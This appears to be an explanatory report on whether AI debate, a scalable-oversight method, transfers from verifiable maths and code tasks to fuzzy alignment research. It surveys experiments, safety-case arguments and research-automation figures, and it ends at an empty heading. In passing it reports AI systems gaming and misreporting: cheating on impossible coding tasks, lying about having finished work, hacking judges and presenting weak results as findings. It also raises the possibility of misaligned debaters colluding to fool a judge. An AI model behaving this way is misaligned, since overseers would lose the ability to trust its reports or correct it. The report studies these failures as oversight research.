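# Whether AI debate that works on verifiable tasks also works on fuzzy research tasks

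## What are debate, verifiable tasks and fuzzy tasks?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check directly. Two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge, usually a human or a weaker model, and the judge decides who wins. A developer can use that verdict as a label on the answer or as a reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several techniques for scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker supervisors oversee stronger systems.

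Recent experiments on debate rely heavily on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models on competition-style mathematics problems, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming contests and abstract grid puzzles. These tasks have answer keys, so experimenters can check whether the judge was right. Researchers hope to use debate on tasks without answer keys, such as open-ended research, but both papers leave open whether their findings carry over to such tasks.

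### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the whole exchange, and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so neither has any reason to let the other's errors pass. If the two models shared a reward, they could do well by agreeing not to point out each other's errors.

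Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". A judge who stopped here might well choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

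The judge in this example never sees a full list of considerations (Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers, the merits of Hawaii). The full case for an answer is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. The hope is that two strong opponents, each looking for the weakest point in the other's case, will choose the path that settles the question. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still watch one game to the end, count the score and form a fair idea of which player is better.

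Debate rests on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because an opponent will expose anything else. Two further hopes depend on this claim. One is that ordinary training methods can find this honest strategy, and the other is that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without debate. In an idealised version with perfect players, debate can settle far harder problems than the judge could check alone.

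Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. A judge who already believes something false may keep believing it, however good the counterargument. A long technical dispute may end on a point that involves concepts the judge doesn't know. They also tried the game informally with human debaters, who argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. Lying turned out to be very difficult, but Irving and colleagues conceded that a reader could accept this result and still doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions. The same doubt applies to questions of research judgement.

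Newer experiments tend to have one debater, the proposer, give an answer and the other, the critic, examine it. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the proposer (still called Alice) writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic (Bob) writes a short critique, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. They sample the judge eight times. Alice's reward is the fraction *r* of the votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, which creates the same incentives as a zero-sum game.

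Under this rule Bob earns more when the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is right. In the 2018 design, by contrast, both debaters could give the same answer and neither earned a reward for fooling the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the harsher rule in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post with the same title as the paper. They compare Bob to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that he may sometimes lie, since his purpose is to challenge Alice's solution. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic choose whether to agree or disagree with the proposer, which makes it more of a checker than an advocate. "Debate" therefore refers to games with rather different incentives.

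### Debate in training and debate at the moment of judgement

Debate can be used to train models. The models play many debates, and the judge's verdicts serve as rewards for updating their weights. The developer wants a proposer that gives good answers on its own, so the debate is needed only during training. At deployment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first response and discard Bob and any later turns. Irving and colleagues planned to do the same in 2018.

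Debate can also help a judge assess an answer without changing any model's weights, which researchers call inference-time debate. Someone who wants to check an answer asks a critic to argue about it before a judge. Elasky and colleagues test this kind of debate. They measure how accurately the judge labels answers, reasoning that an accurate label could later serve as a reward.

Evidence about debate in training does not automatically apply to debate at inference time, or vice versa. Training reinforces whatever wins debates, including exploiting the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long or emphatic arguments. This is judge hacking, a special case of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. A test can easily miss it if the debaters were not trained against the judge. Inference-time debate has a different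 problem when the supervisor already distrusts the models. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try hard to win, and, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton note, two misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Their training approach starts from models that are not yet misaligned enough to do this, and aims to keep them that way.

To find out whether the critic helps, researchers compare debate with a baseline. For judging, this is usually consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer's case. Some earlier studies made consultancy look worse than it needed to by assigning the proposer an answer to defend, sometimes one it would not have chosen. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer, so the only difference from debate is that there is no critic.

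The corresponding baseline for training is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A single model produces answers, a judge model scores them, and the scores become the rewards. This is in effect consultancy used for training. It needs no answer key, so a developer can apply it to almost any task, but the reward is only as good as the judge.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. Kenton and colleagues treat RLVR as an approximate upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve, and ask how far debate can close the gap between RLAIF and RLVR. They can make this comparison only because their problems have reference answers. They point out that a developer with such answers would normally train on them directly and would not need a judge.

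### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

A verifiable task is one whose final answer a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a piece of code with tests. These tasks sit at the crisp end of a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy that the alignment researcher Jan Leike described in 2024. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria for success, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer. It defines a fuzzy task as one without clear criteria, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

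Fuzzy tasks can be easy. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy under this definition because nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus. Yet people do it almost without effort, and a developer can collect their judgements and trust them. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same category, since people can judge it reliably without being able to state the rules.

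Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. One example is judging whether a model that answers truthfully throughout an honesty experiment will also be honest in deployment, where the situations are different and the stakes may be higher. No program can score the answer, and the experts who might score it share assumptions that could be wrong. Asking more reviewers does not remove an error that they all make. Bowkis and colleagues give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to overturn this belief.

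| Kind of task | Example | Who can tell whether the answer is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A maths problem with a known numerical answer | A program |
| Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Whether a picture contains a bus | Almost any person |
| Fuzzy, hard to supervise | What an experiment implies about a model's honesty | Nobody reliably, experts included |

Most real work is partly verifiable and partly fuzzy. Code that passes every test may still be unmaintainable, and a program can check only whether it passes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that nearly all tasks have some fuzzy elements. They add that a coding agent should not pass its tests by subverting what the user wanted, which the tests may also fail to detect. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests judging the fuzzy part by asking a project's maintainers whether they would merge the code.

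Research tasks that look crisp also have fuzzy parts. An automated search for bad behaviour in a model produces definite outputs, but a person or an AI has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Even competition mathematics is not wholly crisp. The answer checker that Kenton and colleagues use checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as correct.

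### Two senses of transfer

Kenton and colleagues say the most critical question they leave open is whether debate's benefits transfer to tasks without verifiable answers. That question has two parts, which could have different answers. This report uses its own, nonstandard names for the two parts.

*Protocol transfer* means that debate rules that give accurate verdicts on verifiable tasks also do so on fuzzy ones. *Policy transfer* means that a model trained on verifiable tasks also behaves better on fuzzy ones. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the mapping from situations to actions that training produces.) Suppose a laboratory trains a model through debates about mathematics and then wants advice on which of two research directions to fund. If judges tend to reach the right verdict when models debate such choices, the protocol has transferred. The policy has transferred if the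 training on mathematics makes the model's advice more careful or more honest when there is no debate.

Either could fail without the other. The judge might do very badly on research questions even if the model has learned a general habit of giving answers that survive criticism. Or debates might work well on research questions, but a model trained only on mathematics might learn only how to do mathematics.

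The idea of policy transfer relies on a distinction that Bowkis and colleagues draw between a true task and a training proxy. The true task is the work the developer wants done, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The training proxy is a related task that is easier to train on, such as predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations. If nobody can score the true task, nobody can directly measure how well skill on the proxy carries over to it. Protocol transfer would help, because developers could use a debate that gave accurate verdicts on the true task to check whether the policy had transferred.

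### Scoring the judge

The share of verdicts that are right can be a badly misleading measure of a protocol's accuracy, even though it is the obvious one. In an invented batch of 100 answers, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. One judge accepts nearly all of them, while another seriously tries to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

| | Judge that accepts nearly everything | Judge that discriminates |
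|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer (true positive, TP) | 79 | 65 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (false positive, FP) | 18 | 4 |
| Rejects a correct answer (false negative, FN) | 1 | 15 |
| Rejects a wrong answer (true negative, TN) | 2 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, but the first accepts 18 of the 20 wrong answers. A developer who used its verdicts as rewards would train the model to give answers like those. Elasky and colleagues therefore regard false positives as more harmful in training than false negatives, which only withhold a reward the model deserved. They also warn that consultancy pushes judges towards agreeing with the proposer, a tendency that accuracy can hide when most answers are correct.

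Macro-F1 deals with this by scoring the judge separately on correct and wrong answers. The F1 score for each class combines precision (the share of answers the judge puts in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of answers belonging to the class that the judge puts there). It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for correct answers and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so wrong answers count for half of it however rare they are. The first judge scores 0.89 on correct answers but only 0.17 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.53.

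The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues use, puts all four counts into one formula:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times R \times C \times W}}$$

Here *A* and *R* are the numbers of answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *C* and *W* are the numbers that are actually correct and wrong (97, 3, 80 and 20 for the first judge). The coefficient runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, through 0, when the verdicts have no correlation with the truth, to 1, when every verdict is right. It falls both when a proposer talks the judge into accepting wrong answers and when a critic talks it into rejecting correct ones. Kenton and colleagues chose it because it is less sensitive than accuracy to the balance of correct and wrong answers, which shifts as a model improves in training. Their working definition of reward hacking is a fall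 in MCC during training.

Both measures need an answer key for sorting the judge's verdicts into the four rows. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes the supervision problem as binary classification in which the truth is "out there somewhere" but the supervisor usually has only proxies for it. He adds that fuzzy tasks may not have a single correct answer, and for tasks without one, the four rows are not well defined.

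## Why does the question matter for automating AI research?

AI companies already delegate a good deal of their research to AI systems and plan to delegate more. When the delegated work has a score, developers can train on the score, so it matters little whether debate transfers to fuzzy tasks. Transfer matters much more once AI systems also choose research directions, design experiments and interpret the results, because developers then need another way to tell good work from bad.

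### What AI systems do and what people keep

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic noted in *When AI builds itself*, so most of the evidence comes from inside AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

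OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew at every stage between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. This measure may understate how much planning the agents do, because it counts text, and a decision to drop a project takes far less text than the code for running one. Still, the small share is consistent with OpenAI's account of who makes the decisions.

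OpenAI's figures on success are less informative about fuzzy work, because OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many fuzzy tasks. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose from January to July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

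Anthropic uses a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

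According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how each was carried out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index, and a second copy of the same model is a poor check on that.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Much of that help came from models assisting researchers who stayed in control, though METR saw signs that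 fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important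 contributions to model training on its own.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credit for computing hardware. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

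The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

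The agents also sought feedback from AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of changing the research. The criticism was reasonably good but helped little, because nothing forced the agents to act on it. Debate training would at least encourage them to address criticism, since it rewards a proposer for work that survives it, provided that the judge can recognise when the work has survived.

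Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one model or its software is less likely to explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and their result may not hold for them.

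Some evidence suggests that the human advantage in research judgement is shrinking. Anthropic compared models with people at picking the better next step in a research session, and its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to the news site gentic.news. But choosing the next step is a far smaller decision than choosing which problem to work on for a year, and gentic.news still lists research taste as an area where people do better.

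### Why errors could go unnoticed

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that if agents take over more of these judgements in alignment research, the results could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage them.

In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, today's agents and human researchers study the next model and estimate how likely it is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This estimate is the overall safety assessment. If it is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming and ask what else could make an assessment wrong.

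Their argument begins with the judgements that an assessment requires. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models and signals from inside the network. Somebody then has to judge how far each result bears on the model's behaviour in deployment. (Somebody also has to combine the results, whose errors may be correlated. This is a separate difficulty for debate.)

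Reviewers can approve such a judgement even when it is wrong. Even ordinary conference review is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. Some of that disagreement is random, and random errors tend to average out over a long training run. Bowkis and colleagues worry about systematic errors, where reviewers keep approving the same kind of mistake.

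Training a model on reviewers' approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. In a made-up example, a model's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training reduces each kind by the percentage that reviewers catch. After training, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain.

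| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 26 | 17 |
| Share of errors missed | 26% | 65% |

Judging by the errors they can see, reviewers would think the model had become about eight times more reliable, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only about a third. Training on approval still improves the research, but it makes the absence of visible errors weaker evidence that the work is sound. If the agents also produce three times as much research, reviewers will miss 51 errors instead of the original 26. The example assumes that training only removes errors, but it might also teach the model to make the remaining ones harder to spot.

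Bowkis and colleagues add other reasons why reviewers may do worse with AI research than with human research. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Future alignment methods may also rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

Direct evidence is necessarily limited for errors that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, especially when the task is hard. But the testers caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many others go unnoticed. The argument that some do rests on how training works and on the record of human judgement in science.

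### Why trial and error may not be enough

Science has made progress despite poor judgement because later work often exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. It also works well for research on AI capabilities, because a developer can change the training method, run a benchmark and see whether the score has gone up.

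Alignment lacks a safe version of this loop. If an assessment is too optimistic, a developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake, and the harm could be irreversible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that not every alignment experiment carries this risk, since researchers can still test methods on models less capable than people, where misbehaviour is often easy to catch. Their concern is that methods that work on those models may fail on stronger ones, so a method's first real test may come in a deployment where failure could cause irreversible harm.

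Experiment design is one of the jobs affected. An experiment meant to test whether a model is honest may measure only whether the model can recognise an honesty test. Both the agent that designed the experiment and the people who approved it may overlook this flaw, which more data from the same experiment would not fix.

Another example is research steering, the choice of which directions to pursue, fund or drop. Bowkis and colleagues count it as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because it requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research overall is broad enough. They point out that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas or put huge effort into unproductive hypotheses. Feedback is also poor, since nobody finds out what an abandoned direction would have produced.

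A badly chosen research direction usually wastes only time and money. Gaps in what the research covers are more dangerous. For example, agents might run fifty sound studies of how a model behaves in conversation and none of how it behaves when it works unattended for a week. A reviewer who checked the studies one by one would find nothing wrong, but a safety assessment based on them could still be badly mistaken.

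### A safety case built on debate

If reviewers' approval is an unreliable reward for this work, developers can train agents on easier proxy tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or they can improve the reward, and debate is one way to do that. Some researchers who run debate-training experiments are thinking mainly of automated alignment research, because the honesty of the systems doing that research would affect every later model they help align. These researchers also hope that an opponent that improves during training will be harder to fool than a fixed grader.

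In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what would have to be true for debate to make a research agent safe. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They do not think anyone could turn their sketch into a strong argument with current techniques.

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses two copies of a slightly superhuman model. One copy helps the developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions, but it cannot run code. The other copy does research in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take one or two weeks of human labour. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that this agent sabotages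 the research, for example by producing false results. Debate training is supposed to make it honest, by which they mean that it gives correct answers.

The safety case consists of four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, to the point where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both debaters play this well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
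3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because developers keep subjecting the agent's work to debate and retraining it on the verdicts.
4. The errors that remain cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim is the one that needs accurate verdicts on research tasks. Buhl and colleagues defend it by imagining a process that would take too many resources to run, in which judges assess every possible line of argument about a question. Their defence requires that this process reach the truth and that debate reach the same result by following a single line of argument. The process will not reach the truth if the judges are systematically wrong about the points where the arguments end.

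Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that judges are good enough by comparing their verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They add that the result may not carry over to fields without such answers. In those fields, developers could check only whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, and these checks would not reveal unknown biases. Some correct research judgements may also be hard to defend by step-by-step argument, because they come from long experience of what tends to work.

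An inaccurate judge would also weaken the rest of the case. A model can master the debate game, as the first claim requires, mainly by hacking the judge. Retraining during deployment relies on the same kind of verdict, so it would reinforce the same errors. The fourth claim rests on the idea of a low-stakes setting, which can be stated mathematically. Let *ρ* be the largest loss that any one decision can cause and *k* the delay before the next retraining. With a perfect training objective, the agent's total shortfall over *T* steps, compared with an aligned agent, can stay within the order of *ρk√T*. The average shortfall per step is then at most of order *ρk/√T*, which shrinks as deployment goes on. A judge with a persistent blind spot does not provide a perfect objective, so this bound would not apply.

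Buhl and colleagues also propose a stricter check on finished papers, in which a specially trained checker debates each paper several times and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps a great deal against random errors. If a judge wrongly passed a bad paper in 20% of debates and each mistake were independent, only about one bad paper in 3,000 would pass five debates in a row. But if the judge passes a paper because of a misconception, it may well do so all five times.

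Much therefore depends on how biased people are about AI research. Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to questions where they expect less systematic bias. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the sketch, argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks. These positions are compatible if a company uses the agent for questions like how software should store its context, which is close to one of the sketch's examples, but harder to reconcile if the agent also helps decide whether the next model is safe. That decision is also not low-stakes, because a single mistake could be catastrophic.

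### How far measurable targets reach

A developer might reply that research agents can be extremely useful without doing fuzzy tasks. Agents have already beaten human experts at several research tasks with a fixed measure of success, including, according to Kirgis and colleagues, making small language models train more efficiently. Anthropic's benchmark scores have been growing almost twice as fast as before while people still supplied much of the judgement. This is a good reply when the goal is to build more capable models, because progress there is fairly easy to measure and a company can achieve a lot by letting agents improve its scores.

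Some alignment research also has a numerical score to improve. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues, parallel agents search for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a superhuman system. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers. The method has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor's score and the strong model's best score, or 0.75. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline.

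But a person chose that measure, and a person still has to judge what a higher score implies about supervising systems that no human can check. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own measures, and a subtle flaw in one of these would affect all later research that optimises for that measure. Measurable targets therefore cover much of the work of carrying out alignment research, but few of the decisions that determine whether it is worth anything. They may even widen the gap between capabilities and safety research, if agents speed up capabilities work more.

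People mostly make the fuzzy decisions themselves today, but this gets harder as the volume of work grows. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a human. That system monitors for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but judging research properly takes even longer. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because expert graders needed days to review each one.

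## Does debate help a weaker judge label answers to code and logic problems?

Debate first produced clear gains in reading comprehension experiments where the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. It helped much less in later experiments where the judge could see everything, as a judge of code or logic usually can. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate can also help when the judge sees everything, but only for some pairs of models.

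### Debates about a hidden text

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them experienced in competitive debating, to argue about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and each debater defended one of them. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which together covered about 3.5% of the story in an average debate.

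Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of cases in which they heard from a single human consultant instead. The experimenters told consultants to defend the wrong answer half the time, and consultants who did so fooled the judge 40% of the time.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, not a significant difference. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's poor use of evidence and partly to its poor lying. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), so an opponent had little deception to expose.

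Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also found gains when the judge could not see the text. The gains shrink when the judge can read it. Elasky and colleagues think this suggests that debaters had helped partly by fetching evidence rather than by helping the judge evaluate it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues let weak judges see mathematics, code and logic problems in full, and found that debate had little or no effect.

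So debate had already failed once to carry over from one kind of task to another, even though all of these tasks had answer keys. It is hard to tell why, because the debate rules, the tasks and the judges all changed together. It is also hard to say which kind of task research resembles more. A judge can read a whole research proposal, but the debaters may know about failed experiments or obscure papers that the judge doesn't.

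The hidden-text experiments were probably easier than research for two reasons. Judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, so they had no strong opinions to overcome, whereas people judging research directions usually have some. Debaters rated about one question in ten as completely arguable, but even on those the judge could try to guess which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and an open research question has no marked answer to guess.

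### The 2026 experiment

Elasky and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the full answer. They used 976 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests+ dataset and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the hidden grid.

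The proposer writes an answer, and the critic, a copy of the same model, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches. In each round they write at the same time, so neither sees the other's current speech. A weaker model from the same developer reads everything and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, which leaves out the critic.

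The experiment also had two shorter formats. In answer-only judging, the judge sees only the problem and the answer, as a plain AI grader would in RLAIF. In single critique, the judge also sees the critic's opening statement but none of the later speeches.

The table gives macro-F1 for the five pairs of models, with gains in points (one point is 0.01). The models all date from 2025 and 2026 and come from Alibaba (Qwen), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Opus).

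| Debaters and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
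| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. For the other two, a gain of more than about five points is unlikely, but the results don't prove that debate had no effect.

Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject more wrong answers. The verdict shares in Elasky and colleagues' paper imply that the larger Qwen pair's judge accepted about 61% of wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate. The Gemini judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers fell from about half to under a quarter. The rate at which judges rejected correct answers changed by less than three percentage points in all three pairs. This pattern suits training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

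Even after debate, the Opus judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with about 70% after consultancy, so a developer who used its post-debate verdicts as rewards would reward nearly half of the wrong answers. Part of the judge's gain also depends on the baseline, because it rejected many correct answers when it saw only the answer. The critic's opening statement made it accept correct answers 33 percentage points more often, but also wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

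The extra computation and text from a second consultant could not replace a critic that checked the answer. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which produced and defended its own answer, to the two Qwen pairs, both of which worked on code. Macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points for the larger pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller.

Rebuttals did not help either. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. For the larger Qwen pair, the single critique used about half as many tokens as the full debate. This result applies to labelling answers with fixed models, and rebuttals could still matter when models train on the verdicts.

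### A better judge shrinks the gain

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues first told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example and find a specific input that makes the code fail before rejecting an answer. They then removed these instructions and, separately, replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters. The macro-F1 scores below are for Qwen3.5-122B's answers to the programming problems.

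| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

The debate score hardly moves, while the consultancy score rises with each change. The sceptical instructions had apparently encouraged the smaller judge to invent faults in correct programs when no critic was present. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the more dependable estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points may be inflated in the same way. (Simpler instructions are not always better. They lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format.)

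Debate adds little when the judge is as capable as the debaters. This is not a strong argument against debate, which is meant for cases where no such judge exists. But because the gain shrinks as the judge gets closer to the debaters in capability, a single estimate of debate's effect is hard to interpret without knowing how capable the judge was.

### When a critic helps

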